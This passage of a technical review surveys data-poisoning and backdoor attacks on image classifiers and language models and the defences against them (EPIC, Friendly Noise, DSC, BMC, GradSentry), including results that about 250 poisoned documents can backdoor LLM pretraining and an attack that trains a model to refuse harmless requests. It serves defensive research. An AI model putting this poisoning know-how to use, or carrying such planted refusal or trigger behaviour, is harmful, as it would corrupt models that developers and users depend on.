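| Poisoned pictures among them | 58 | 60 | 57 |

EPIC discarded about 40% of the dataset but only about 12% of the poison (60 of 500 pictures). Removing 40% at random would have caught around 200 poisoned pictures. Yet nearly all the attacks failed, which fits the claim that only a few poisoned pictures matter. If about 40 of the 500 were effective, they could all be among the 60 that EPIC caught, while most of the ineffective ones escaped removal because they were in large groups. Losing 20,000 pictures might also have disrupted the attacks regardless of which ones were removed. Han and colleagues didn't determine which poisoned pictures were effective, so we can't tell from their results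 which explanation is right.

Accuracy fell from about 95% to 88% with EPIC, but the discarded pictures may not account for the whole drop. Deep k-NN, another defence in the same test, removed fewer than 250 pictures, yet accuracy was still only about 90%. Something else in the training setup must have lowered accuracy for the defended networks.

In transfer learning, EPIC removed about 9,200 pictures, including between 75% and 96% of the poisoned ones, with no loss of accuracy. The Bullseye Polytope attack still succeeded in up to 15% of trials, compared with 1% in the original tests.

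The clearest disagreement is on Tiny-ImageNet. Yang and colleagues reported that EPIC lowered the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 40% to 0% and reduced accuracy by about four points. Han and colleagues found that the attack succeeded in 30% of trials with or without EPIC, which removed 40,000 of the 100,000 pictures and lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 55.7%. Both results come from few trials (10 and 20), so chance may explain part of the difference.

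An attacker who knows about EPIC could try to make effective poisons whose gradients form a group. Yang and colleagues expect this to take a lot of computation, but they didn't test it.

### Friendly Noise: disrupting the poison without finding it

*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022), published soon after EPIC by the same researchers, describes a defence that removes no pictures. (This Liu is not the one who studied backdoor training with mutual information.) The defence relies on the observation that effective poisons are fragile. A small change to a picture can alter its gradient a lot only if the loss is very uneven around it, so a further small change should spoil the gradient match.

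Their method adds two kinds of noise to every training picture. The first, which they call friendly noise, is the largest change to each picture that barely affects the network's prediction, and the method computes it after about five epochs. The second is fresh random noise at every training step.

Liu and colleagues compared friendly noise with EPIC against gradient matching, with changes of up to 16 steps. Both defences lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 0% over 20 trials. Accuracy was 93.5% with no defence, 91.5% with friendly noise and 90.0% with EPIC-0.1. Friendly noise took 37 minutes, and EPIC took 48.

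Friendly noise and EPIC-0.1 performed similarly against Sleeper Agent, with attack success rates of 21.5% and 23.9% and almost the same accuracy. EPIC-0.2 lowered the success rate to 9.1%, but accuracy fell to 86.2%. ABL, which unlearns the examples with the lowest loss, left the attack with a 67.2% success rate in this test and had an accuracy of only 81.3%.

EPIC still seems better for transfer learning. With friendly noise, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 35% of trials and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 79.4%. In Han and colleagues' test with changes of the same size, EPIC limited the attack to a 15% success rate and kept accuracy at 94.6%. The two tests used different setups, but the difference in accuracy is large.

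### Poisoning a live stream

Some models keep training on new data as it arrives. According to *PACOL* (2023), poisoning such a stream gives an attacker more flexibility than poisoning a fixed dataset, and can do more damage, because the attacker can design each batch for the model's current state.

Accumulative poisoning, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses this advantage in two phases. The attacker first sends batches that lower accuracy only a little but leave the model fragile, then sends a final batch that makes accuracy collapse in a single training step. Researchers call this final batch the "trigger batch", but it is unrelated to the trigger in a backdoor. The attacker aims to lower accuracy on everything, not to control the answer for one picture.

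The final batch works by reversing the usual effect of training. A step that lowers the loss on normal data also lowers it on other normal data, because their gradients point in similar directions. The attacker instead chooses a batch whose gradient points away from that of clean data. The attacker minimises the product

$$g_{\text{clean}}^{\top}\, g_{\text{final}},$$

where $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the gradient of the loss on a set of clean examples and $g_{\text{final}}$ the gradient on the poisoned final batch, both for the weights the model has after the earlier batches. When this product is strongly negative, a step that lowers the loss on the poisoned batch raises it on clean data. The attacker designs the earlier batches to move the weights to a point where the final batch can do the most damage, while keeping accuracy within a normal range.

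### Comparing the current model with an earlier one

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, propose a way to recognise these batches. (This is a different Zhu from the one behind decoy shortcuts.) The attacker designs the poison for the current model, so it should affect an older copy of the model differently. The defender can test this by giving the same picture to both and measuring how much their answers differ. For a picture $\hat{x}$, the Memorization Discrepancy is

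$$\mathbb{D}\big(f(\hat{x};\, \theta^{t-k}),\; f(\hat{x};\, \theta^{t})\big),$$

where $f$ gives the probabilities the model assigns to each class, $\theta^t$ are its current weights and $\theta^{t-k}$ its weights $k$ epochs earlier. $\mathbb{D}$ is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two lists of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is $\sum_c p_c \ln(p_c/q_c)$.

Suppose there are three classes, and the older model gives both a clean picture and a poisoned picture probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the current model gives the clean picture 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the discrepancy is about 0.03. If it gives the poisoned picture 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the discrepancy is about 0.90.

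The name "Memorization Discrepancy" is a little misleading. The defender computes the measure when a picture arrives, before the current model trains on it, so the result doesn't show whether the model has memorised the picture in the leave-one-out sense.

The table gives the average discrepancy on CIFAR-10 for clean pictures, then poisoned ones, for three kinds of network and several gaps between the two copies of the model.

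| Network | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | 28 epochs | 36 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.43 / 0.73 | 0.40 / 1.04 | 0.73 / 4.02 | 2.46 / 4.10 |
| VGG-11 | 0.52 / 0.33 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 1.98 / 3.65 | 5.70 / 14.54 |
| Small network | 0.43 / 1.04 | 0.53 / 0.95 | 1.05 / 3.74 | 1.89 / 5.80 |

How well the score separates poisoned pictures from clean ones depends heavily on the gap. For ResNet, the poisoned pictures scored more than five times as high as the clean ones at a gap of 28 epochs, but less than twice as high at 36. For VGG-11, they scored lower than the clean ones at five of the nine gaps that Zhu and colleagues tested, and clearly higher only from 28 epochs. These figures are averages, so the scores of individual poisoned and clean pictures may still overlap.

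Clean pictures of an unfamiliar kind can also score high. Zhu and colleagues tested a model trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs of house numbers and found that the discrepancy of these photographs grew less with the gap than that of poisoned pictures. They also argue that such pictures are easy to filter out because they look so different.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why poisoned pictures stand out more as the gap grows. It relates the extra discrepancy of poisoned pictures to how much the model's loss on clean data has fallen between the two copies. The proof assumes that a similar relationship already holds at each point in training, so the theorem adds little to the experiments. The relationship also did not hold in the first few epochs, which they attribute to unstable training.

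### Discrepancy-aware Sample Correction

Zhu and colleagues use the measure in a defence called Discrepancy-aware Sample Correction (DSC), which alters suspicious pictures instead of discarding them. DSC assumes the model first trains on clean data (for 40 epochs in the experiments). The defender saves a copy of the model from this period, usually from epoch 20 for CIFAR-10.

When a new batch arrives, DSC computes the discrepancy between this copy and the current model for each picture. If the value is below a threshold, DSC leaves the picture alone. Otherwise, it changes the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the current model's loss on the recorded label:

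$$\tilde{x} \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal{B}[x,\epsilon]}\big(\tilde{x} - \delta\cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{\tilde{x}}\, \ell(f(\tilde{x}), y))\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its value in the picture as received. After each step, DSC measures the discrepancy again. It stops when the discrepancy is no longer above the threshold, or after a fixed number of steps. Once DSC has processed the whole batch, the model trains on the corrected pictures.

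The attacker altered the pixels to make training harmful, and the correction tries to undo those changes. Stopping early protects clean pictures from unnecessary changes. The method relies on the labels being right, which they are in this attack. If a picture of a dog had the label "truck", the same procedure would make it look more like a truck to the network.

The threshold rises as the stream continues, because even clean pictures score higher as the current model moves further from the saved copy. The threshold for batch $m$ is $P = \mu + \tau m$, and the defender estimates $\mu$ and $\tau$ from clean data. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues used $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.02$, so the threshold was 0.52 for the first batch and 0.70 for the tenth.

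### What the correction achieved

Zhu and colleagues compared DSC with two other defences. Gradient clipping limits how far a single batch can move the weights. Adversarial training, in the version they used, applies the same kind of correction as DSC to every picture, not only the suspicious ones. The table gives accuracy in percent after 100 clean batches, then after an attack. The model started at 86.3% on CIFAR-10, 94.6% on SVHN (the house numbers) and 59.0% on CIFAR-100.

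| Defence | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 / 50.4 | 93.4 / 70.4 | 55.8 / 32.6 |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2 / 75.1 | 94.5 / 88.3 | 60.2 / 43.8 |
| Correcting every picture | 77.2 / 75.3 | 89.9 / 88.7 | 49.5 / 44.4 |
| DSC | 84.7 / 77.3 | 94.7 / 88.8 | 55.0 / 45.4 |

DSC had the highest accuracy after the attack on all three datasets, but only by 0.1 to 2.0 points. Its main advantage over correcting every picture is that it does much less harm when the stream is clean. DSC has less of an advantage over gradient clipping, which came within 2.2 points of it under attack and did better on clean CIFAR-10 and clean CIFAR-100. Gradient clipping is also much faster, taking 0.03 seconds for a CIFAR-10 batch compared with 0.32 seconds for DSC.

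No defence prevented the damage entirely. Even with DSC, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by nine points, more than half of them before the final batch. With no defence, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 75.7% after a single preparatory batch, so a defender who monitored it closely might have noticed a problem before it dropped to 50.4%.

DSC's detection was imprecise. On a clean stream, 28% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 24% of CIFAR-100 pictures exceeded the threshold, so DSC altered them needlessly. Raising the threshold lets more poison through. In one test, 12.5% of the attacking examples escaped correction at a low threshold, 37.5% at a medium one and 87.5% at a high one, while accuracy rose from 80.8% to 83.7% and then 87.1%.

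The defender also has to match the threshold to the saved copy. When Zhu and colleagues used a copy from epoch 30 but kept the threshold they had set for epoch 20, accuracy after the attack dropped from 77.3% to 63.6%. Adjusting the threshold brought it back to 76.8%.

In these tests the attacker could see the current weights, which few real attackers could. When the attacker had to design the poison on an older copy of the model, accuracy with DSC was slightly higher, between 78.2% and 79.7%. Zhu and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows about the measure and tries to keep the discrepancy low. Tightening this restriction weakened the attack, and the final batch's damage to an undefended model shrank from 30 points to about 5. They didn't report how well the restricted attack worked against DSC, so it might still do more damage than a stronger attack that DSC detects.

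### Why the method doesn't yet work on a fixed dataset

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't yet work for training from scratch on a fixed, poisoned dataset. DSC needs a copy of the model saved before the attack, and a network trained on poisoned data from the first epoch has no such copy. The saved and current copies disagree because the poison is tailored to the model at one moment, but an attacker must prepare a fixed dataset in advance, so its poison isn't tailored in this way. The network also sees every example in each epoch, so an earlier copy would differ from the current one partly through ordinary learning.

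Nobody seems to have published an independent test of Memorization Discrepancy or DSC. The closest recent work concerns continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence that gives each task a detection score and discards the suspicious ones. Its experiments compare this defence with EWC and iCaRL, two established continual-learning methods, but not with DSC.

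## Language models: repeated triggers and single-pass training

A model that learns from a live stream usually trains on each batch only once, and pretraining a language model is similar. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of documents. If it goes through the collection only once, the defender has no losses from later epochs to compare. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to teach it to follow instructions, and may go through that set several times.

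Poison also looks different in text. The trigger can be a rare word, a sentence, a grammatical construction or even a style of writing. The attacker may want the model to give a wrong label, insert a malicious link, produce gibberish or answer a dangerous question it would normally refuse. Since the loss on a document is an average over its tokens, a few poisoned words in a long document may barely affect it.

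### Memorising a word instead of an example

Under the leave-one-out definition, a network can learn a backdoor while barely memorising any single poisoned example. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* by asking whether a model has memorised the trigger itself, which they call element-wise memorisation.

They represent each text as a grammatical tree with its words filled in. An element is any part of the tree, such as a word, a phrase or a sentence structure. A model $M$ has β-memorisation of a trigger element $e_t$ with target label $y_t$ if

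$$P\big(M(x \oplus e_t) = y_t\big) \ge \beta$$

for every text $x$ that doesn't contain the element and that the model doesn't already give the target label. The symbol $\oplus$ means adding the element to the text.

Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and the trigger is the meaningless word "tf". If adding "tf" to any negative review makes the classifier call it positive at least 95% of the time, the model has 0.95-memorisation of "tf". This is nearly the same as an attack success rate of 95%, but it has to hold for every review, not just on average.

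### A bound on the backdoor's error

Wang and colleagues argue that repetition causes this kind of memorisation. They define the duplication frequency of an element as $Q(e) = N_e/|D|$, where $N_e$ is the number of training examples that contain it and $|D|$ the size of the dataset. Their theorem states that the more often the trigger appears, the lower the upper bound on the backdoor's error on new texts. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

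$$R(M) < \hat{R}(M) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln d + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N_e}}.$$

Here $R(M)$ is the expected loss on new texts that contain the trigger, measured against the target label. $\hat{R}(M)$ is the average loss on the poisoned training examples, and $d$ is the number of different models that training could produce. The proof covers two-class classifiers and treats the poisoned examples as a random sample of all texts with the trigger. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to be from its expected value.

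With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is 0.45 for 25 poisoned examples and 0.14 for 250. So if the model fits all 250 poisoned training examples perfectly, the backdoor's expected loss on new texts is below 0.14.

The bound is useless for real networks, which have far more than 1,000 possible settings. A network with 100 million 16-bit weights has $2^{1{,}600{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. With 692 poisoned examples, the bound's second term would be about 900, even though the proof assumes a loss between 0 and 1.

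The theorem also can't support the paper's claim that successful backdoors need repeated triggers, because an upper bound can show that many copies are enough but not that a few are too few. The evidence for that claim is an experiment on SST-2, a set of 6,920 sentences from film reviews. With 25 or fewer poisoned examples, both attacks succeeded less than half the time.

Wang and colleagues state the theorem in terms of frequency, but only the count $N_e$ appears in the bound. For a fixed dataset, the two are interchangeable. If the dataset grows while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the frequency falls but the bound doesn't change.

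### Removing the memorised trigger

Wang and colleagues turn this into a defence called Bad Memorization Cleanser (BMC). BMC first trains a model on the whole dataset, including any poison. It then counts how many examples contain each word, phrase, sentence structure and writing style, and treats any that appear in more than 0.5% of examples as a possible trigger. On SST-2, this threshold cuts 15,104 different words to 368 candidates.

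Most of the candidates are ordinary words such as "the", so BMC tests each one on the trained model. It adds the candidate to the training examples that lack it and measures how often this switches the model's prediction to one particular label. If the rate is 85% or higher, BMC removes every training example that contains the candidate. Finally, it trains a new model on the remaining data. The whole process took nearly four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

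Like the defences for images, BMC is based on the idea of memorisation, but it finds the poison by counting elements and testing a finished model, without using losses from training.

The main experiments used BERT, a small, older language model, to classify text from three datasets: SST-2, HSOL (social media posts, some of them offensive) and AG's News (news articles sorted by topic). Each of the four attacks used a different trigger: a rare word, a sentence, a grammatical structure or a biblical style. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the four attacks. CUBE is an older defence that clusters a model's internal representations, and "perfect cleaning" means that the researchers removed all the poisoned examples and no others.

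| Dataset | No defence | CUBE | BMC | Perfect cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 28.9 | 20.6 | 20.3 |
| HSOL | 92.2 | 30.6 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| AG's News | 95.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Average | 93.4 | 20.8 | 11.2 | 10.0 |

BMC reduced the average success rate from 93.41% to 11.20%, while accuracy on ordinary texts fell from 92.74% to 91.89%. The backdoor accounts for little of the remaining 11%. Even a model trained on perfectly cleaned data assigns about 10% of the triggered texts to the target class, perhaps because rewriting a review in biblical style can obscure whether it is positive.

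CUBE's average is worse mainly because it failed completely in one case, against the rare-word trigger on HSOL. BMC has a clearer advantage on clean-label poison. On SST-2, it cut the success rate of a clean-label attack from 96.39% to 10.82%, while CUBE left it at 95.48%.

BMC can also wrongly flag an ordinary word as a trigger if the word strongly predicts a label. On HSOL it found the attacker's rare word but also flagged three common insults, because adding any of them to a harmless post made the model classify it as offensive. Wang and colleagues say that removing the posts with these insults has no significant effect, but accuracy fell from 95.64% to 90.22%.

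The paper reports only one test of BMC on a larger model, Alpaca 7B, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion weights. The model was fine-tuned on data containing 1% poison that taught it to write negatively about Joe Biden. BMC lowered the attack success rate from 44.5% to 0%, and the average answer quality, which GPT-4 rated on a scale from 1 to 10, went from 5.0 to 4.9.

### When the model sees each document once

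In a single pass, the defender can record one loss for each document, when the model trains on it. These losses are hard to compare. A document near the start of training has a high loss because the model has learned very little, but the same document might have a low loss near the end.

The defender could save copies of the model during pretraining and run the whole collection through each of them, which would produce a kind of loss trajectory. If Alex and colleagues' estimate of the computation such passes require for BaDLoss also holds for a language model, recording the losses under three saved copies would roughly double the computation needed for pretraining.

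If poisoned documents share a trigger, the model can learn from the early ones to predict what follows the trigger in later ones. The loss on a poisoned document could then fall before the model has trained on it, and this fall would reflect a shared rule rather than memorisation of that document.

### About 250 documents at every size

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much poison an attacker needs in pretraining (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common estimate of the most efficient amount, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and twice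 that amount per weight.

For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained with three random seeds, for 72 models in total. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attacker's goal was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

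Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is very high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also began to work at a similar stage of training across model sizes, particularly with 500 documents.

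In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when each poisoned training step contained many, perhaps because it then took fewer steps on poisoned data.

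Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch to switch to German, the attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Under a formula they fitted to these results, a dataset 100 times larger needs only about 17% more poisoned examples to reach 80% success. They warn that other formulas could fit the data too.

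This agrees with the count in Wang and colleagues' bound, though the bound is far too loose to explain it. A larger dataset also gave the attacker more documents in which to insert poison.

A backdoor has to survive later training to affect users, but Souly and colleagues didn't test this with realistic safety training. In a simplified test on the German backdoor, they fine-tuned the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The attack success rate fell almost to zero for Pythia and below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also didn't test whether a more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned data.

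The gibberish documents would also be unusually easy to filter out. The researchers drew each random token from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so even a model that has learned the backdoor perfectly can only guess which token comes next. Its average loss on these tokens would be about $\ln 200{,}000 \approx 12.2$, far above that of normal text. ABL isolates the examples with the lowest losses, so it would never find these documents, but a simple filter for strange text probably would. The German poison is fluent text, so it should be much harder to catch with such a filter.

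### Removing a fixed share of a growing dataset

Suppose an average document has 1,000 tokens. The 13-billion-weight model then trained on about 260 million documents, of which 250 were poisoned.

ABL isolates 1% of the data, which would be 2.6 million documents here. Even if these included every poisoned document, more than 99.99% of them would be clean. Raising the loss on this set would mostly damage what the model had learned from ordinary text. This is a much more extreme form of ABL's difficulty with Narcissus.

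BaDLoss removes 40% of the data, or 104 million documents. It discards about the same proportion of clean data as it does in a small dataset, so a low poisoning rate doesn't by itself make this kind of removal fail. But the amount of clean data discarded grows with the dataset while the amount of poison stays constant. The defender would lose 104 billion tokens to remove 420,000 poisoned ones. Removing a smaller share would be enough only if nearly all the poison ranked among the very strangest documents, and web text contains many strange documents that no attacker wrote.

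A constant number helps the defender in one way. Since 100 poisoned documents were too few in these experiments, the defender might only have to remove 150 of the 250, provided the attacker hadn't planted more. Removing 40% of all training documents at random would leave about 150 poisoned ones, which is between the 100 that failed and the 250 that worked.

BMC's cut-off has the same problem with scale. Wang and colleagues consider 0.5% low enough because attacks below 0.85% rarely worked in their tests, but 0.85% of SST-2 is about 59 examples. A similar number, 50 to 90, worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they made up less than 0.1% of the 100,000 examples. BMC wouldn't test that trigger at its default setting. The defender could lower the cut-off, but on SST-2 each halving roughly doubled the number of words to test, from 190 at 1% to 368 at 0.5% and 717 at 0.25%.

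### Looking for poison during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning over several epochs makes loss trajectories available again. Telltale has already worked on small text classifiers, and *SEEP* (2024) describes another defence for text that starts from training dynamics and then searches the model's internal representations. There is much less evidence from larger models that follow instructions, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) calls defences for such models underexplored.

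The behaviour an attacker chooses may affect how much the poisoned examples stand out. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) introduces an attack that trains a model to refuse harmless requests about a chosen topic. The paper argues that this requires a smaller change than teaching the model a new kind of answer, because the model can already refuse and only has to start its reply differently. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the same 100 prompts in both ways, training it to refuse produced smaller gradients. The losses on the poisoned examples may therefore also look fairly ordinary.

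The researchers also tried four existing defences in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model by submitting changes to its weights. When two of the ten participants were malicious, the model still refused 91% to 97% of requests about the chosen topic. These defences compare the weight changes, so the test gives little evidence about loss trajectories.

Short fine-tuning runs also leave little to record. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), a model fine-tuned for three epochs on 1,252 examples had learned its backdoor by about the end of the first epoch. Recording the loss after each epoch would give a defender three values per example, all from about when the model learned the backdoor or later. More frequent measurements would help, but each one needs another pass through the data.

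*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes older defences that try to keep the model from learning the backdoor by limiting either the amount of fine-tuning or the size of the model. These defences rely on the model learning its ordinary task before the backdoor, the opposite of what ABL assumes. Wang and colleagues tested one of them, Moderate-fitting, on SST-2 with the language model RoBERTa. The rare-word attack succeeded 11.08% of the time and the grammatical trigger 41.85%, compared with 5.63% and 29.07% under BMC.

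### Gradients instead of trajectories

Other recent work measures how an example would change the model, without following the example through training. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses this approach to trace losses of safety back to training data. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to filter out backdoor examples before fine-tuning.

GradSentry computes the gradient of each example's loss for the model's last layer, which turns internal representations into scores for each token. This gradient is a large table of numbers, and its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ measure its strength in separate directions. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, divides each by their sum to get $p_1, \ldots, p_{16}$, and computes the spectral entropy

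$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j.$$

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because they train the model on both the ordinary task and the backdoor. GradSentry looks for a gap between low and high scores and removes the examples above it.

GradSentry was tested by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets with four attacks and 10% poison. It caught all the poison in all 16 tests, and no attack succeeded afterwards. It was less precise on WebQA, one of the datasets, where its F1 score (which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) was between about 70% and 73%. Because it caught all the poison, these scores mean that only 54% to 58% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

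Answer length may explain part of this success. All four attacks added the same invitation to click on a malicious link to the answer. If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, a one-token answer gives a gradient with a single non-zero singular value, and each further token can add another. Answers in such datasets are often a few words long, so high entropy may partly reflect a longer answer than usual. An attack that replaced one short answer with another would be a better test.

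GradSentry also scores each example separately, which may not always be enough. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to implant a backdoor alone but implant one reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format, both in language models and in an image classifier. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature should cause the bad behaviour. The clean examples lack the trigger, so they show the model that the trigger is what matters.

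## False alarms on clean data, and how well the defences have been tested

On WebQA, more than 40% of the examples GradSentry flagged were clean. Every defence in this family flags some clean data, because poison is only one reason a network might learn an example in an unusual way.

### Why clean examples look suspicious

Garg and colleagues examined the images with the highest loss curvature in several unpoisoned datasets. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, some of these images had plainly wrong labels and the rest were ambiguous, such as 4s that look like 9s. In FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the high-curvature images included unusual handbags and pictures labelled as trousers that also showed a shirt. One ImageNet photograph showed both red wine and a corkscrew, which are separate classes, so either label would have been correct.

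Images of dark, low-contrast clothes in FashionMNIST also tended to have high curvature. Nothing is wrong with these images, and filtering them out could make a network worse at recognising dark clothes.

Removing a mislabelled picture does no harm and may even help, but removing a rare, correctly labelled one is more harmful, according to Feldman and Zhang. They argue that natural data has a long tail, in which a class contains a few common kinds of picture and many rare ones. Suppose a training set has hundreds of trucks photographed from the side and only one photographed from above. The network can learn little from the side views about how a truck looks from above, so it has to memorise that one picture. If the test set also contains a truck seen from above, the network will probably classify it correctly only because it memorised the first one.

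Other strange pictures are outliers that resemble nothing in the test set. Nothing in a single strange picture shows whether it is a useful rare case or an outlier, so a network that does well on rare cases will also memorise some outliers.

To test the argument, Feldman and Zhang estimated how much each training example $i$ helps with each test example $j$:

$$\text{infl}(i, j) = q_{\text{in}}(i,j) - q_{\text{out}}(i,j),$$

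where $q_{\text{in}}(i,j)$ is the probability that a network classifies $j$ correctly when $i$ is in its training set, and $q_{\text{out}}(i,j)$ the same probability when $i$ is missing. They found many pairs in which a highly memorised training picture improved accuracy on a very similar test picture. Removing the most memorised examples also lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

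A defender who looks only at how the network learns each example also has difficulty telling unusual clean examples from mislabelled ones. An image of a truck seen from above and an image of a dog mislabelled "truck" may both have a high loss for many epochs, but only the truck image is worth keeping.

### Rare classes lose the most

Alex and colleagues measured how unevenly BaDLoss discards clean data on GTSRB, where some traffic signs are much rarer than others. With all six attacks present, BaDLoss rejected 95.1% of the poisoned pictures. It also rejected 25.5% of the clean pictures in the largest tenth of the classes, which averaged 1,298 pictures each, and 52.5% in the smallest tenth, which averaged 140.

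At those rates, a class of 1,298 clean pictures would keep about 967 and a class of 140 would keep about 66. The larger class would go from nine times the size of the smaller one to almost fifteen times.

The reference set may add to the problem caused by the erratic loss trajectories of small classes, since a random draw of 250 pictures would include only about one from a class of 140. Alex and colleagues suggest taking a fixed number from each class but didn't test this. On the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, even one picture per class would require a reference set four times as large.

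Clean accuracy on GTSRB fell by only 2.3 percentage points, but accuracy on rare signs could have fallen much more, because these signs are also rare in the test set and have little effect on the average. Alex and colleagues don't report accuracy for each class. They point out that running several attacks at once is probably the worst case, because it makes training less stable.

### When there is no poison to find

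Gao and colleagues, who designed Telltale, argue that most real datasets contain no poison, so a detector has to perform well on clean data. They ran three detectors on the 50,000 pictures of unpoisoned CIFAR-10, where every flagged picture is a false alarm. ASSET flagged 37.02% of the pictures (18,510), Confusion Training 6.59% (3,295) and Telltale 1.24% (620). They call Confusion Training's rate negligible, which understates the needless removal of thousands of clean pictures.

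Some other defences isolate or discard a fixed share of the data whether or not it contains poison. ABL would isolate 500 pictures from a clean copy of CIFAR-10, and BaDLoss would discard 20,000. These methods rank examples by how suspicious they are, but a defender can't use them to confirm that a dataset is clean.

Telltale's clustering step could in principle be used to tell whether a dataset is poisoned, but in practice the number of pictures it flags is a poor guide. Telltale flagged about 584 pictures when CIFAR-10 contained 500 BadNets pictures, fewer than the 620 it flagged when there was no poison. With Narcissus, it flagged about 329.

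The defender could look at the flagged images. Hundreds with the same patch would be obvious, but 24 with faint Narcissus triggers would be much harder to spot among 305 clean ones.

### How many of the flagged images are poisoned

A low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if poison is rare. If $\pi$ is the poisoning rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned is

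$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table applies this to Telltale's results on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images. The BaDLoss figures are based on the best case, in which the 40% of images removed included all the poison.

| Test | Poisoned images | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Poisoned share of flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telltale, BadNets | 500 | about 500 | about 84 | 86% |
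| Telltale, Narcissus | 25 | 24 | about 305 | 7% |
| BaDLoss, seven attacks | about 4,000 | at most 4,000 | at least 16,000 | at most 20% |

Telltale's false positive rate was higher against Narcissus (0.61%) than against BadNets (0.17%), but this explains only part of the difference. At 0.17%, Telltale would still have flagged about 85 clean images along with the 24 poisoned ones, so only 22% of the flagged images would have been poisoned. For that share to reach 90%, Telltale could flag no more than two of the 49,975 clean images.

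The same arithmetic makes detectors look better in tests with a lot of poison. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the poisoned examples and flags 1% of the clean ones. If 10% of the dataset is poisoned, as in most of Li and colleagues' ABL experiments, 91% of the flagged examples are poisoned. If only 0.05% of the dataset is poisoned, that share falls below 5%.

The problem gets worse if most datasets are clean. If a company used Telltale to screen 100 datasets the size of CIFAR-10, and only one contained the BadNets attack, the measured rates imply about 61,400 false alarms from the 99 clean datasets and about 500 correct detections from the poisoned one. Fewer than 1% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

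### Deleting pictures and accusing people

These percentages matter little to a developer who deletes every flagged picture, because leaving a backdoor in place is usually worse than losing some clean data. The main exceptions are small datasets and rare classes, where deletion may leave no similar pictures to learn from.

Gao and colleagues warn that a data company could wrongly accuse honest contributors. If it treated every flagged picture in the Narcissus test as proof of an attack, it would be wrong 93% of the time.

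Counting the flags for each contributor would help identify the attacker. Suppose 100 people each supply 500 pictures, and one of them supplies all 25 poisoned ones. With Telltale's rates, an honest contributor would have about three flagged pictures on average and the attacker about 27, so the attacker would stand out even though most of the flagged pictures came from honest people.

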